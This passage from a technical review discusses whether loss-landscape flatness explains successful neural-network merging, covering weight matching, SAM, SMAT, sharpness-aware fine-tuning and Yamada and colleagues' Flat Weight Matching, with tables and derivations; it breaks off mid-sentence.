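Two networks can have a good average even if their directions aren't aligned. Straight-through estimator matching, the slower data-based method from *Git Re-Basin*, is designed to minimize the loss of the merged network, regardless of the distance between the parents. Ito and colleagues applied a version of it to the same pairs of networks.

| Networks | Barrier, weight matching | Barrier, straight-through | Distance removed, weight matching | Distance removed, straight-through | Alignment of large parts, straight-through |
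|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 6.6% | 0% | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.167 | 0.119 | 7.0% | 0% | 0.01 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | −0.183 | −0.342 | 17.9% | 2.9% | 0.08 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | −0.033 | −0.037 | 20.3% | 8.9% | 0.21 |

The barriers were about as low as with weight matching. But for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, the parents stayed as far apart as before, and their important directions were practically unrelated. The two methods must therefore reach a low loss in different ways, which matters more when merging three or more networks.

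The ResNet-20 result is less secure than it looks, because in the further set of three trials the averages made after straight-through matching had loss barriers of about 0.45 and lost around 14 percentage points of accuracy. VGG-11 provides better evidence, because its averages lost only five or six points after straight-through matching, fewer than after weight matching.

### Can both findings be right?

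Ito and colleagues' results rule out one version of the flatness explanation. They show that an average can have a low loss even when a second-order estimate, extended from the parents to the midpoint, predicts a very high one. Successful merging therefore does not require the parents' curvature to be as low as that estimate would require.

Flatness between the parents can still be relevant, since a barrier near zero means that the loss is flat along the line. For the Fashion-MNIST perceptrons, for example, the change in loss is −0.183 over a distance of 100. By the exact midpoint formula, the loss therefore bends upwards on balance, with a weighted average curvature of about 0.00015. The average lies in a shallow bowl, which the curvature at the parents doesn't show.

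A badly scaled estimate can also be useful for comparing networks, just as a thermometer that always reads 40 degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer. Ito and colleagues report averages for each type of network, but not whether the pairs with higher estimates also had higher barriers. Pittorino and colleagues did find a ranking of this kind, and the newer results don't contradict it.

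The two groups also measured flatness at different scales. A second-order estimate uses only the landscape immediately around each parent. Pittorino and colleagues added noise of up to about half the size of each weight to their perceptrons, which moves a network by about half the length of its weight vector. If two networks have weight vectors of equal length at right angles, their average is 0.71 of that length from each. The noise therefore moved the perceptrons up to about 70% of the distance to the average, although in random directions. For VGG16, the noise went up to only about 5% of each weight's size, or 7% of that distance, and the flattest pairs still had a barrier of 20%. Flatness over a wide region is a more plausible predictor of successful averaging than curvature at a point, but this comparison is only suggestive because it involves different networks.

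Neither group changed flatness while keeping the distance and the rest of the training the same. Until someone does, the correlation between flat solutions and low barriers could come from flatness, closeness, or whatever in the training produced both.

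## Does training towards flat minima make networks easier to average?

Some training methods produce flatter solutions than others, so researchers can change the method and see whether the averaged networks improve. Nearly all of these experiments use networks that branch off from a shared model or begin fine-tuning from one. Such networks usually have little or no loss barrier between them, so the experiments mostly measure how well the averaged network performs. Only a few results concern networks with different random starts, where averaging may not work at all.

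### A gain is not the same as a missing barrier

Researchers who merge networks trained from a shared starting point often report the gain, which is the accuracy of the average minus that of its parents. Two identical copies of a network have no barrier between them, but averaging them gains nothing. Moayedikia similarly notes that fine-tuned networks that never move away from the base model merge perfectly but haven't learned their tasks.

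Flatness can even reduce the gain from averaging. In the quadratic bowl that Choi and Kim studied, averaging lowers the loss by β²c/8, where β is the distance between the parents and c is the curvature. At a distance of 2, the loss falls by 0.5 if the curvature is 1, but by only 0.05 if it is 0.1. If the two parents in each bowl have equal loss and lie on opposite sides of the minimum, both averages land at the minimum, and the steeper bowl has the larger gain only because its parents are worse. Gains are therefore most informative when the parents being compared are about equally good.

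### Noise during training

Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, measured gains in networks that share most of their training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 2,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate and saved a checkpoint every 20 passes. They then trained two copies of each of the 100 checkpoints for another 30 passes with a falling learning rate and averaged each pair. They repeated this with different training settings.

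They explain the results with the effective noise scale. SGD estimates the gradient from a small batch, so every step contains a random error whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size B. The learning rate η multiplies the error, so it multiplies the variance by η². But a higher learning rate also needs fewer steps to cover the same ground, in proportion to 1/η, so the random movement that builds up is proportional to η/B. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next one. If it carries over a share μ, each gradient eventually counts 1/(1 − μ) times. This gives

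effective noise scale = η / (B(1 − μ))

With a batch size of 128 and momentum of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.2 gives a noise scale of 0.0156, and a learning rate of 0.01 gives 0.0008. The full definition also includes the variance of the gradient across examples, which depends on the data and on any random image distortion.

At these settings, the median gain was 1.2 percentage points for the higher learning rate and 0.2 points for the lower one. The parents were about equally accurate in both cases, at around 75%, so the higher learning rate led to better averages.

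Neither learning rate nor batch size predicted the gain on its own. With batches of 16 images, higher learning rates steadily reduced the gain, but with batches of 128 or 256 they increased it. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the gain against the noise scale instead, the curves lined up. The gain rose with noise up to an intermediate level, then fell. They saw the same pattern in 1,220 merged copies of another image network, DenseNet-121, trained on Tiny-ImageNet.

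Weight decay had a similar effect, although it isn't in the formula. In a network with normalisation layers, scaling up the weights doesn't change the outputs, but it reduces the effect of a training step of a given size. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which keeps the effective learning rate high. On Tiny-ImageNet, the median gain was 1.2 points with a weight decay of 0.0005 and 0.5 points with other values. A perceptron without normalisation layers showed no such trend.

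*CABS+* (2026) also found a best learning rate for merging fine-tuned models. Merged performance peaked at 81.30% with a learning rate of 0.00002 and fell when the rate rose to 0.00005. The overlap between the models' updates kept shrinking as the rate increased. The paper's explanation is that less overlap means fewer conflicts, but beyond some point it also means less useful knowledge in common.

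### Flatter networks can gain less

Several of Zhang and colleagues' own measurements are evidence against crediting flatness for the gains, even though noisy training has a reputation for finding flat minima, partly because of Keskar and colleagues' experiments with small batches.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned a CLIP image model on satellite photographs at different learning rates, with three random seeds for each rate, and merged the copies in pairs. The lowest rate, 0.000001, led to a flatter region than the highest, 0.0001, but the gain from merging was only a quarter as large. Across all the rates, the correlation between learning rate and gain was 0.98. A low rate probably leaves the copies close together, in which case the loss is flat along the short line between them and averaging has little to improve. The best average came from a rate of 0.00003, because the highest rate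 produced the largest gain but made the individual models worse.

They also measured sharpness directly, using the eight largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, and found that solutions from higher learning rates were sharper. This measure isn't adjusted for the scale of the weights so, by Dinh and colleagues' rescaling argument, differences in scale could explain some of the result.

A further test used task arithmetic, a merging method that multiplies each network's update (its final weights minus those of the base model) by a coefficient and adds the results to the base. If accuracy changes little as the coefficient varies, the landscape is flat in that direction. Higher learning rates gave a flatter landscape for networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, but a sharper one for networks trained only on CIFAR-10, where the base was the checkpoint just before the split. In both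 settings, higher rates increased the gain from plain averaging until training became unstable.

Plots of the loss around pairs of CIFAR-100 networks show the same mismatch. At low and high noise, a broad, flat region connected the two networks. At the intermediate noise level that was best for merging, the loss dipped between them.

Zhang and colleagues link the gains to differences in what the two copies learn. They ran 2,048 test images through both copies and compared the signals in the last hidden layer. The higher the learning rate, the less alike the signals were and the larger the gain. Ensembles similarly benefit when their members make different mistakes. But the copies must still be compatible enough to average, which may be why too much noise reduces the gain.

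Noise reduction probably contributes too. When each copy was replaced with a running average of its last few checkpoints (stochastic weight averaging), merging the two copies helped less, but the final accuracy was about the same. Apparently, averaging within each run had already provided some of the benefit.

Loss can stay low along a line between two networks even if the surrounding landscape is flatter at some points than at others. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) measured both loss and curvature on low-loss lines between networks split from a shared training run. For a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100, changes in curvature became more important relative to changes in loss as training went on.

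### Networks with different random starts

Zhang and colleagues also trained pairs of ResNet-18s from separate random starts and aligned them with weight matching. A higher learning rate gave a wider low-loss region and a flatter path between the matched networks. Settings that produced larger gains for networks with a shared start also tended to work better for these pairs.

This is the most direct support in their paper for the idea that flatness helps to merge separately trained networks, but it has clear limits. The evidence for wider regions comes from two-dimensional slices of the landscape, which can miss steep directions outside the plane. They also rescaled the axes of some plots to make the regions easier to compare. Their printed formula for the gain after matching subtracts one parent's accuracy from the other's and omits the merged network. This is presumably a slip, but it leaves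 the exact measure unclear.

The wide regions in the slices can be consistent with the large Hessian eigenvalues. Ma, Kunin and colleagues saw a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one. A network at the bottom of the small well would look sharp by its Hessian but flat over longer distances, which matter more for merging.

The learning rate also affects properties other than flatness. Ito and colleagues found that higher learning rates reduced the share of large singular values in a network's layers, which left weight matching with fewer important directions to align. That could lower the loss barrier even if flatness had no effect.

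In small language models, higher learning rates tended to lower the barrier but did not remove it. Zhang and colleagues trained six-layer GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text from separate initializations and merged them in three ways: without alignment, after weight matching, and after learning an alignment from the merged model's loss. No merged model had a lower loss than the models it combined.

### Does SAM lead to a different basin?

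SAM optimizes directly for flatness, but Kaddour and colleagues found a high barrier between a SAM solution and an ordinary one, so the two are in different basins. Flatness alone doesn't explain this, because stochastic weight averaging gave a solution that was almost as flat but stayed in the ordinary basin. For their wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 673 after ordinary training, 265 after stochastic weight averaging and 237 after SAM.

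It isn't clear that SAM caused the barrier. Frankle and colleagues found that two ordinary runs from identical initial weights usually have a high barrier between them too, unless they share some of their training. The weight-averaged solution had an advantage because it was an average of checkpoints from the ordinary run. A fairer comparison would include a second ordinary run and a second SAM run. In one graph-learning task, Kaddour and colleagues found that the SAM and ordinary solutions did appear to share a basin in the test loss.

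SAM solutions can also lie close to a steep rise in the loss. On the line through the SAM solution and the ordinary one, the loss after a short step towards the ordinary solution was about twice the loss after an equal step away from it. Averaging checkpoints from the SAM run moved the solution away from such rises and cut the image network's largest eigenvalue from 237 to 117. The averaged network was 2.2 points more accurate than the ordinarily trained one, compared with 1.8 points for SAM alone.

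Other choices of optimiser also affect connectivity. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) reports much larger barriers between perceptrons with one hidden layer when they were trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, than when they were trained with SGD.

Results differ when the networks start from a shared pretrained model. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one such model on ImageNet four times, twice with SAM and twice without, and averaged the fine-tuned models in pairs.

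| Pair | Mean accuracy of parents | Accuracy of average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ordinary | 79.24% | 79.78% | 0.54 |
| SAM and SAM | 79.60% | 79.85% | 0.25 |
| Ordinary and SAM | 79.47% | 80.04% | 0.57 |

The mixed pair produced the best averaged network, so using SAM for only one of the networks did not prevent merging. Two SAM networks gained about half as much from averaging as two ordinary ones, and their average was slightly better only because the original networks were better. With only one pair of each kind, these differences could partly be chance. On altered versions of ImageNet, the average of the two SAM networks was 44.4% accurate, compared with 46.5% for the average of the two ordinary ones.

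### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Combining networks fine-tuned for different tasks is harder, because each network's update can interfere with what the others have learned. Lee, Jung and Baik (2025), in *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning*, treat interference as a movement of the weights. Let τₜ be the update from fine-tuning on task t and αₜ its coefficient in the merge. Merging moves network t by

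d = (αₜ − 1)τₜ + sum over the other tasks s of αₛτₛ

The first part shrinks the network's own update, and the second adds the other networks' updates. For a plain average of two networks, d for the first network is ½(τ₂ − τ₁), half of the way to the second.

Lee and colleagues want each network to have a low loss on its own task, and they want that loss to rise little after merging. The loss before merging plus the rise equals the merged network's loss on that task, so both goals reduce to minimizing the loss at θ + d, where θ is the network's weights and d is the change that merging makes to them. SAM also minimizes the loss at shifted weights, but it uses a small uphill step instead of d. Because d depends on the other networks' updates, which are unknown during fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues replace it with the uphill step from ASAM, a version of SAM that lets larger weights move farther.

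This replacement is the weakest part of the argument. There is no particular reason to expect the other tasks' updates to point in the worst direction for task t. Averaging also shrinks the network's own update in a partly predictable way, which an uphill step doesn't imitate. In a plain average of eight networks, for example, each update shrinks to one eighth of its size.

Lee and colleagues also offer a proof that their method helps. They expand the combined loss on two tasks and show that, at the midpoint, it differs from the mean of the two networks' losses by

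−(β²/8)(c₁ + c₂) + remainder

where c₁ and c₂ are the curvatures of each network's loss on its own task, along the line between the two. Reducing the largest Hessian eigenvalue limits the size of the first term. But when the curvatures are positive, that term is negative, so it makes the average better than a straight-line estimate. Any barrier has to come from the remainder, which the proof does not bound. The result shows that flatter networks can make the loss closer to a straight line, but it does not show that they make the average better.

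The experiments are more persuasive. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two CLIP image models on eight tasks, including recognising cars, textures, traffic signs and digits, then merged the eight fine-tuned versions of each model. The two models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, divide images into patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, respectively. TIES, one of the merging methods, drops the smallest weight changes and settles conflicts between positive and negative changes by a vote.

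| Model | Merging method | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, sharpness-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Plain average | 65.72% | 66.76% |
| ViT-B/32 | Task arithmetic | 68.23% | 69.45% |
| ViT-B/32 | TIES | 74.57% | 75.45% |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain average | 71.58% | 71.84% |
| ViT-B/16 | Task arithmetic | 73.40% | 76.77% |
| ViT-B/16 | TIES | 77.94% | 80.14% |

Merged accuracy rose in every case, from 0.3 points for the plain average of the ViT-B/16 networks to 3.4 points for task arithmetic with the same networks. Some of the increase came from the individual ViT-B/32 networks, which also became about half a point more accurate. With sharpness-aware fine-tuning, the plain average of these networks kept only 73.6% of their accuracy, compared with 72.9% without it. Training also took nearly twice as long.

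The method helped much more when the merge moved the weights too far. Lee and colleagues gave each of the eight updates a coefficient of 0.4, more than three times the 0.125 of a plain average. At this setting, the method raised accuracy from 46.3% to 57.3% for ViT-B/32 and from 46.9% to 71.4% for ViT-B/16. The wider low-loss region therefore meant that the coefficient did not have to be chosen as carefully.

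Other methods designed to find flat minima did not reliably help. With task arithmetic on ViT-B/32, stochastic weight averaging reached 68.6%, barely above ordinary fine-tuning. A method that trains with random changes to the weights reached only 62.5%, and another variant of SAM reached 64.4%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how each method chooses its changes to the weights. If so, training towards a flat minimum isn't enough to make a network easy to merge.

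On four language tasks with the model Flan-T5, the merged model's mean accuracy rose from 46.5% to 51.5%, but its accuracy on one of them, judging whether film reviews are positive, fell from 64.1% to 45.3%. The paper also reports that the merged model kept a mean of 75.5% of the original networks' accuracy, but its figures for the four tasks average only 65.4%, compared with 54.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

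SAMerging, the method in *Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2025), applies SAM at the merging stage instead.

### Training for the merge itself

SMAT trains networks on simulated merges, so it does not have to rely on an uphill step as a substitute. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMAT*, use three ordinary training steps followed by one special step, in which they change the network's weights temporarily:

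1. They multiply the network's update by a random number between 0.2 and 1 (0.1 and 1 for image models), as a merge might.
2. They remove a random half of the changes to the main weight matrices and double the rest, because some merging methods drop part of each update.
3. They add random noise to every weight to stand in for the other networks' updates.

They then compute the gradient at the changed weights and use it to update the original weights. This takes no more gradient computations than ordinary training and adds less than 2% to the training time.

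The next table compares plain averages after three kinds of fine-tuning. The CLIP models learned eight image tasks, and the Llama language models learned seven text tasks. Scores are means over the tasks and range from 0 to 100. The sharpness-aware method is the one from Lee and colleagues.

| Model | Parents, ordinary | Parents, sharpness-aware | Parents, SMAT | Average, ordinary | Average, sharpness-aware | Average, SMAT |
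|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 89.26 | 90.61 | 89.27 | 67.22 | 67.57 | 73.83 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93.97 | 94.28 | 93.66 | 80.27 | 81.58 | 87.05 |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 54.43 | 55.20 | 56.61 | 39.88 | 38.05 | 42.59 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 62.88 | 62.05 | 61.23 | 55.43 | 57.09 | 57.99 |

For ViT-B/32, sharpness-aware training improved the parents by 1.4 points but their average by only 0.4, so the drop from merging grew. SMAT left the parents' performance unchanged and improved their average by 6.6 points. Sharpness-aware training reduced the drop from merging for two of the four models and increased it for the other two, while SMAT reduced it for all four.

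Sharpness-aware training did better with other merging methods. It raised the mean score across five methods, including plain averaging, by 1.1 to 2.0 points, while SMAT raised it by 2.5 to 3.8 points. SMAT was not always the best. For the smaller Llama model, OrthoReg had the highest score under plain averaging (43.85), though it encourages orthogonality within the update matrices and doesn't aim at flatness.

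SMAT's success is partly evidence for flatness. If the random changes are small enough for a second-order expansion, the expected loss in the special step is approximately

L(m) + ½ tr(HC)

Here m is the mean of the simulated weights, C is their covariance, and H is the Hessian at m. The second term penalises curvature. The noise penalises it equally in every direction, by ½σ² tr(H) for noise of size σ, and the random scaling adds a penalty on curvature along the network's own update. The first term is the loss at m, which does not depend on flatness. For the Llama models, m lies 60% of the way from the base model to the fine-tuned one, so SMAT also trains the network to work at a point between them.

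Gu and colleagues tested each part of the training by leaving out one at a time for the smaller Llama model. The mean merged score fell by 2.1 points without the noise, 1.3 without the scaling and 1.1 without the removal of changes. Plots for six tasks also showed wider low-loss regions after SMAT than after ordinary fine-tuning. These plots varied the size of the network's own update and the amount of the other networks' updates, so they measured flatness in the directions that merging moves the weights.

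The noise also moved the weights much further than SAM's usual step. Noise of size 0.002 in each of a billion weights moves a network by about 63 units, whereas Foret and colleagues used a radius of 0.05 for ResNet-50. The two distances aren't directly comparable, because the networks differ and most random directions are harmless. But the noise does train the network to tolerate changes much larger than SAM's radius.

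Measuring curvature may not help predict which merges will fail. Moayedikia fine-tuned transformers from a shared model with three random seeds and calculated the interference between their updates, taking into account the curvature of each task's loss. Merging did more damage when interference was higher, but how far merging moved the weights predicted the damage at least as well.

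## What happens when a flatness term is added to the matching cost?

Weight matching picks the neuron order that brings two networks' weights closest together, ignoring how steeply the loss rises between them. If flatness determines which averages work, accounting for the loss as well should produce better orders. Yamada and colleagues tried this with Flat Weight Matching, which barely improved on plain weight matching. However, the term they added doesn't measure flatness, so the result is weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems.

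### What can reordering change?

Let Π be the matrix that reorders all of B's weights at once, so that π(b) = Πb. Reordering leaves the network's function alone, so L(Πw) = L(w) for every weight vector w. Differentiating this equation once and then twice gives

∇L(Πb) = Π∇L(b)

H(Πb) = ΠH(b)Πᵀ

The second line means that reordering only relabels the axes of the Hessian, so its eigenvalues and trace stay the same. The worst loss within a radius, the average loss under noise and their scale-corrected versions also stay the same, because reordering preserves distances and the size of each weight. Adding any of these measures at B to the matching cost would add the same number for every neuron order, so the best order would not change.

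A useful term has to involve A as well. The slope and curvature of the loss at B in the direction of A both depend on the order. The flatness around the average can also vary, since each order gives a different average.

The curvature of B's loss in the direction of A could in principle distinguish between neuron orders that weight matching can't. Suppose B has two neurons, each with an incoming weight of 1, and its loss has a curvature of 10 along one of these weights and 0.1 along the other. A's incoming weights are 3 and 1. Counting only these weights, B is 2 away from A in either order. If B's sensitive neuron is matched with A's weight of 3, moving B halfway to A changes the sensitive weight by 1, and B's loss rises by an estimated 5, to second order. In the other order, the same move changes the insensitive weight by 1, and the estimated rise is 0.05.

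### Digits and rotated digits

Yamada and colleagues studied a harder problem than merging two networks trained on the same data. They trained network A on MNIST and network B on the same digits turned by a fixed angle, matched B to A by weight matching, and tested the average on an equal mixture of both datasets. The loss on the mixture is

L_AB(w) = ½[L_A(w) + L_B(w)]

where L_A is the loss on upright digits and L_B the loss on turned ones. The table also gives each network's accuracy on the other's data, averaged over the two networks. The distances are in the paper's own units.

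| Rotation | Distance after matching (× 10⁻⁵) | Accuracy on the other's data | Training loss of the average | Accuracy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.84 | 98.47% | 0.008 | 98.49% |
| 15° | 3.96 | 95.22% | 0.062 | 97.53% |
| 30° | 4.00 | 75.26% | 0.217 | 94.69% |
| 45° | 4.05 | 45.96% | 0.390 | 89.68% |
| 60° | 4.07 | 26.28% | 0.804 | 80.33% |
| 75° | 4.06 | 17.06% | 1.098 | 74.19% |
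| 90° | 4.03 | 14.79% | 1.280 | 70.86% |

Yamada and colleagues define the barrier as the training loss of the averaged network, without subtracting the parents' losses. This doesn't affect comparisons between neuron orders, because reordering B's neurons doesn't change either parent's loss.

Between 0° and 90°, the loss of the average grew 160-fold while the distance grew by only 5%, so distance explains almost none of the increase in loss. Yamada and colleagues argue that the loss grows because, as the datasets diverge, even the closest pair of solutions have high losses on each other's data. A is at a minimum of L_A, and L_A rises steeply as the weights move from A towards B.

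This barrier differs in kind from the ridge between two networks trained on the same data. The second-order estimate for that ridge relied on two parabolas that could not both describe the same loss. When the networks are trained on different datasets, each parabola describes a different loss, so the two no longer contradict each other. In Yamada and colleagues' plots for a pair trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the losses look roughly convex along the line between the matched networks.

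Flatness is therefore more likely to matter here than in most of the experiments so far. Yamada and colleagues show that if both losses are quadratic and have no curvature, the averaged network keeps a low loss on the mixture. They call this an "obvious consequence of strong assumptions".

But the flatness has to be in the right direction. The networks used here are fully connected, so their architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, and a 90° turn only moves pixels to new positions. Training on the turned digits is therefore the same problem as training on upright ones with the inputs reordered. The B networks at 0° and 90° should be equally flat, apart from chance, by any measure that ignores direction, but only one of them merges almost perfectly with A.

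### A measure that ranks datasets but not neuron orders

Yamada and colleagues used a measure that does take direction into account. They call it sharpness and define it as

½[(b − a)·∇L_A(a) + (a − b)·∇L_B(b)]

where b already has its neurons in the chosen order. Each product is the slope of one network's loss in the direction of the other network, multiplied by the distance between them. After weight matching, the measure rose from 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ at 0° to 3.77 × 10⁻⁴ at 60°, then slipped to 3.72 × 10⁻⁴ at 75°.

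In the paper's first version, *Revisiting Permutation Symmetry for Merging Models between Different Datasets* (Yamada, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023), the accuracy of the averaged network across the seven rotations has a rank correlation of −0.75 with distance, −0.85 with sharpness and −1 with the averaged network's training loss. Taken alone, the correlation with sharpness looks like good support for flatness.

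This result is less impressive beside the other columns of the table. The angle has a rank correlation of −1 with accuracy. Each network's accuracy on the other's data has a rank correlation of +1 and can be computed without merging the networks. With only seven cases, anything that tends to rise with the angle will correlate strongly with accuracy, whether or not it affects the averaged network.

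Comparing different neuron orders for one pair of networks removes the effect of the angle. Yamada and colleagues compared 30 orders at 90° and found that the slopes correlated poorly with the test loss of the average. A shorter distance didn't mean a lower test loss either. Only the training loss of the average predicted the test loss well, which is unsurprising because it is the same quantity measured on different images.

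The two results are compatible. Across a whole school, children with bigger feet read better because foot size and reading ability both increase with age, but within one class, shoe size is a poor guide to reading ability. The angle has the same role as age in this example. A matching method chooses between orders for a single pair of networks, so the poor correlation is the relevant one.

However, the 30 orders are not a fair sample of all possible orders. Yamada and colleagues produced them with Flat Weight Matching itself, using 25 settings of its main parameter, three limits on the number of search steps and five random seeds, so every order came from a search for short distances, low slopes or a mixture of both. This selection narrows the range of both quantities, which can hide a correlation that would appear across a wider range. It can also create an artificial trade-off, in which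 the orders with the shortest distances have higher slopes.

The 375 runs produced 30 different orders, so most changes of setting, step limit or seed led to an order that another run had already found.

### Flat Weight Matching

Flat Weight Matching chooses the order π that minimises

β‖a − π(b)‖² + (1 − β)(a − π(b))·∇L_B(π(b))

The first part is the ordinary weight-matching cost, and the second is the slope of B's loss at B in the direction of A, multiplied by the distance. Here β, which earlier stood for distance, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two parts, and β = 1 gives plain weight matching.

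The extra term takes little computation. Reordering B's weights reorders the gradient in the same way, so the gradient at B has to be calculated only once for the whole search. The search also needs no images from A's dataset.

Yamada and colleagues reasoned that A and B are close but not equal even after matching, so their average lies some distance from both. If the loss is flat between them, that distance should do little harm. They included a slope only for B, arguing that SGD had already made the landscape around A flat. But the same argument applies to B, which they had also trained.

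They compared Flat Weight Matching with weight matching on two networks, one trained on MNIST and the other on Fashion-MNIST, giving each kind of clothing the same label as one of the digits. Weight matching gave an average with 55.61% accuracy on the mixture of the two datasets, hardly better than the MNIST network alone (53.21%), while a network trained on both datasets reached 94.03%. They describe the improvement from Flat Weight Matching as marginal even at β = 0.01, the best value they tried, and list the method under "Failed Idea" in the paper's appendix.

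Picking the best β after seeing the results tends to overstate a method's benefit, which makes the small gain look even less promising. The trial also leaves out easier cases. Ainsworth and colleagues had already used plain weight matching to remove the barrier between two networks trained on MNIST, so an extra term could add nothing there. Networks of ordinary width trained on CIFAR-10 would have been a useful middle case, because weight matching only partly works for them.

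### Why did the gradient term do so little?

Yamada and colleagues blame the use of local gradients, which are indeed a poor guide to the loss far from the two solutions. The flatness term also has more basic problems.

The flatness term is a signed slope, so minimising the cost favours directions in which B's loss falls steeply. If three orders have slopes of −5, 0 and 5 towards A, the method scores the order with slope −5 as better than the flat one with slope 0. Squaring the slope, or taking its absolute value, would at least have favoured slopes near zero. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so the term vanishes for every order, however sharp the minimum is.

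A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what the method does when the gradient isn't zero. Let g = ∇L_B(b). Since the gradient reorders with the weights, the cost is

β‖a − Πb‖² + (1 − β)(a − Πb)·Πg

Expanding this produces several quantities that are the same for every order, namely ‖a‖², ‖b‖² and b·g. Without them, the cost becomes

−2β a·Πb + (1 − β) a·Πg = −2β a·Π(b − ηg), where η = (1 − β)/(2β)

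Weight matching maximises a·Πb, and Flat Weight Matching maximises a·Π(b − ηg). So for any β above zero, Flat Weight Matching is exactly weight matching after moving B one gradient step of size η down its own loss. Anyone with weight matching code could run it by replacing B's weights b with b − ηg, then applying the permutation it finds to the original b before averaging.

The step size is 0.5 at β = 0.5 and 49.5 at the best value, β = 0.01. Yamada and colleagues trained a network with a learning rate of 0.1 in a related experiment, so a step size of 49.5 gives a step about 500 times as large as an ordinary training step with the same gradient.

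Near a minimum b*, the gradient is approximately H(b − b*), so it depends on how far B was from its own minimum when training stopped, and in which direction. That has no obvious connection with A. The gradient contains no information about A's data or about the loss between the two networks, where the barrier is.

The part of the gradient that lies along b has no effect on the order that weight matching chooses. A classifier that already gets its training images right can usually lower its loss by scaling up its outputs, so the remaining gradient may well push towards larger weights. If −g points exactly along b, then b − ηg is a longer copy of b, and weight matching chooses the same order for both.

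The rest of the gradient can change the order, though not necessarily for the better. Suppose A's two neurons have incoming weights of 2 and 1, and B's have 1.1 and 1.0. Weight matching keeps B's order because that scores 2 × 1.1 + 1 × 1.0 = 3.2, while swapping scores 3.1. If the gradient is 0.01 for B's first weight and zero for its second, a step of 49.5 moves the first weight from 1.1 to about 0.6. Swapping now scores 2.6 and keeping the order scores 2.2, so Flat Weight Matching swaps the neurons. With a gradient of 0.001, the first weight would still be larger and the order would stay the same. A small gradient can easily change the order only when the two orders have nearly equal scores.

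A step this long also overshoots the minimum in all but the flattest directions. A step of 49.5 multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − 49.5c along a direction with curvature c. It lands almost exactly on the minimum when c = 0.02, but when c = 1 it lands on the other side, 48.5 times as far away as before. The moved network has a higher loss than B along every direction with curvature above about 0.04.

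The method could fail in two ways, depending on the size of the gradient. A very small gradient would barely change the order, while a larger one would match A to a point that may be much worse than B. The marginal improvement and the small number of distinct orders fit the first possibility better, but Yamada and colleagues don't report the size of the gradient.

### Weighting the average by curvature

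Yamada and colleagues also tried using curvature only after matching, to change where they put the merged network rather than the order, but this failed too.

Suppose both losses are quadratic, with curvature matrices F_A and F_B. The loss on the mixture is lowest where the two slopes cancel:

F_A(w − a) + F_B(w − b) = 0

which gives

w = (F_A + F_B)⁻¹(F_A a + F_B b)

Each network has more influence over the weights to which its own loss is more sensitive. The paper uses the Fisher information matrix for F. This matrix measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter the network's predicted probabilities, and it is usually close to the Hessian for a well-trained classifier. The paper gives two definitions of the combined matrix that differ by a factor of two. The formula here uses the consistent one, since the other would halve every weight even if A and B were identical.

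In theory, weighting the average by curvature can greatly reduce the loss. For example, two networks might have two weights each, with A at (0, 0) and B at (1, 1). A's loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second, and B's has the reverse. The plain average, (0.5, 0.5), raises the loss on the mixture by 1.26. The curvature-weighted average is about (0.01, 0.99), well off the straight line between the networks, and raises it by only 0.05.

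The weighted average of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks was less accurate than the plain one, though the first version of the paper describes the difference as small. Yamada and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to numerical instability. The formula divides by the combined curvature, which is close to zero in flat directions. Flatness was supposed to make merging easier, but it makes this calculation unreliable. If the true curvatures in those directions are around 10⁻⁸ and the estimates are off by a similar amount, the merged weights can take almost any value.

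A simpler way to limit the damage is to add a small constant to every curvature, so that the formula falls back on the plain average in flat directions. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the failure is due to the inversion, the quadratic assumption, or both.

Yamada and colleagues also used the diagonal of the Fisher matrix to measure how important each weight is to its network. If good reorderings worked by placing A's important weights opposite unimportant ones in B, they should reduce the overlap between the two networks' important weights. Straight-through estimator matching merged these networks much better than weight matching did, but its reorderings did not reduce the overlap for either rotated digits or Fashion-MNIST.

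### An earlier matching cost with curvature in it

There is very little evidence on flatness terms in matching. The accuracy test of Flat Weight Matching covers one pair of datasets and one kind of network. No later methods paper appears to compare a cost that includes flatness or curvature with plain weight matching on the same networks. Recent work has pursued other approaches. The 2026 method from Ito and colleagues looks for the order with the least interference. *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* (2026) merges only the most similar neurons of two networks, keeps the rest separate, and leaves the choice of matching method open. The overview *Model Merging* (2026) presents the three algorithms from *Git Re-Basin*.

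A suitable cost would not be hard to write down. If we ignore interactions between weights, the second-order estimate of the rise in the loss on the mixture is

(1/16) × sum over matched weights of (h_A + h_B)(a − b)²

where a and b now stand for a single matched pair of weights, and h_A and h_B for the curvatures of the two losses along them. With the neighbouring layers fixed, this is a sum over pairs of neurons, so the assignment algorithm that weight matching uses would work here too. The full Hessian would be much harder to handle, because the cost of pairing two neurons would then depend on how the others in the layer were paired.

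Something close to this existed before weight matching. He, Zhou and Thiele (2018), in *Multi-Task Zipping via Layer-wise Neuron Sharing*, wanted to fit several networks on a phone by letting them share neurons. Their cost for merging a neuron with incoming weights w_A and another with incoming weights w_B is

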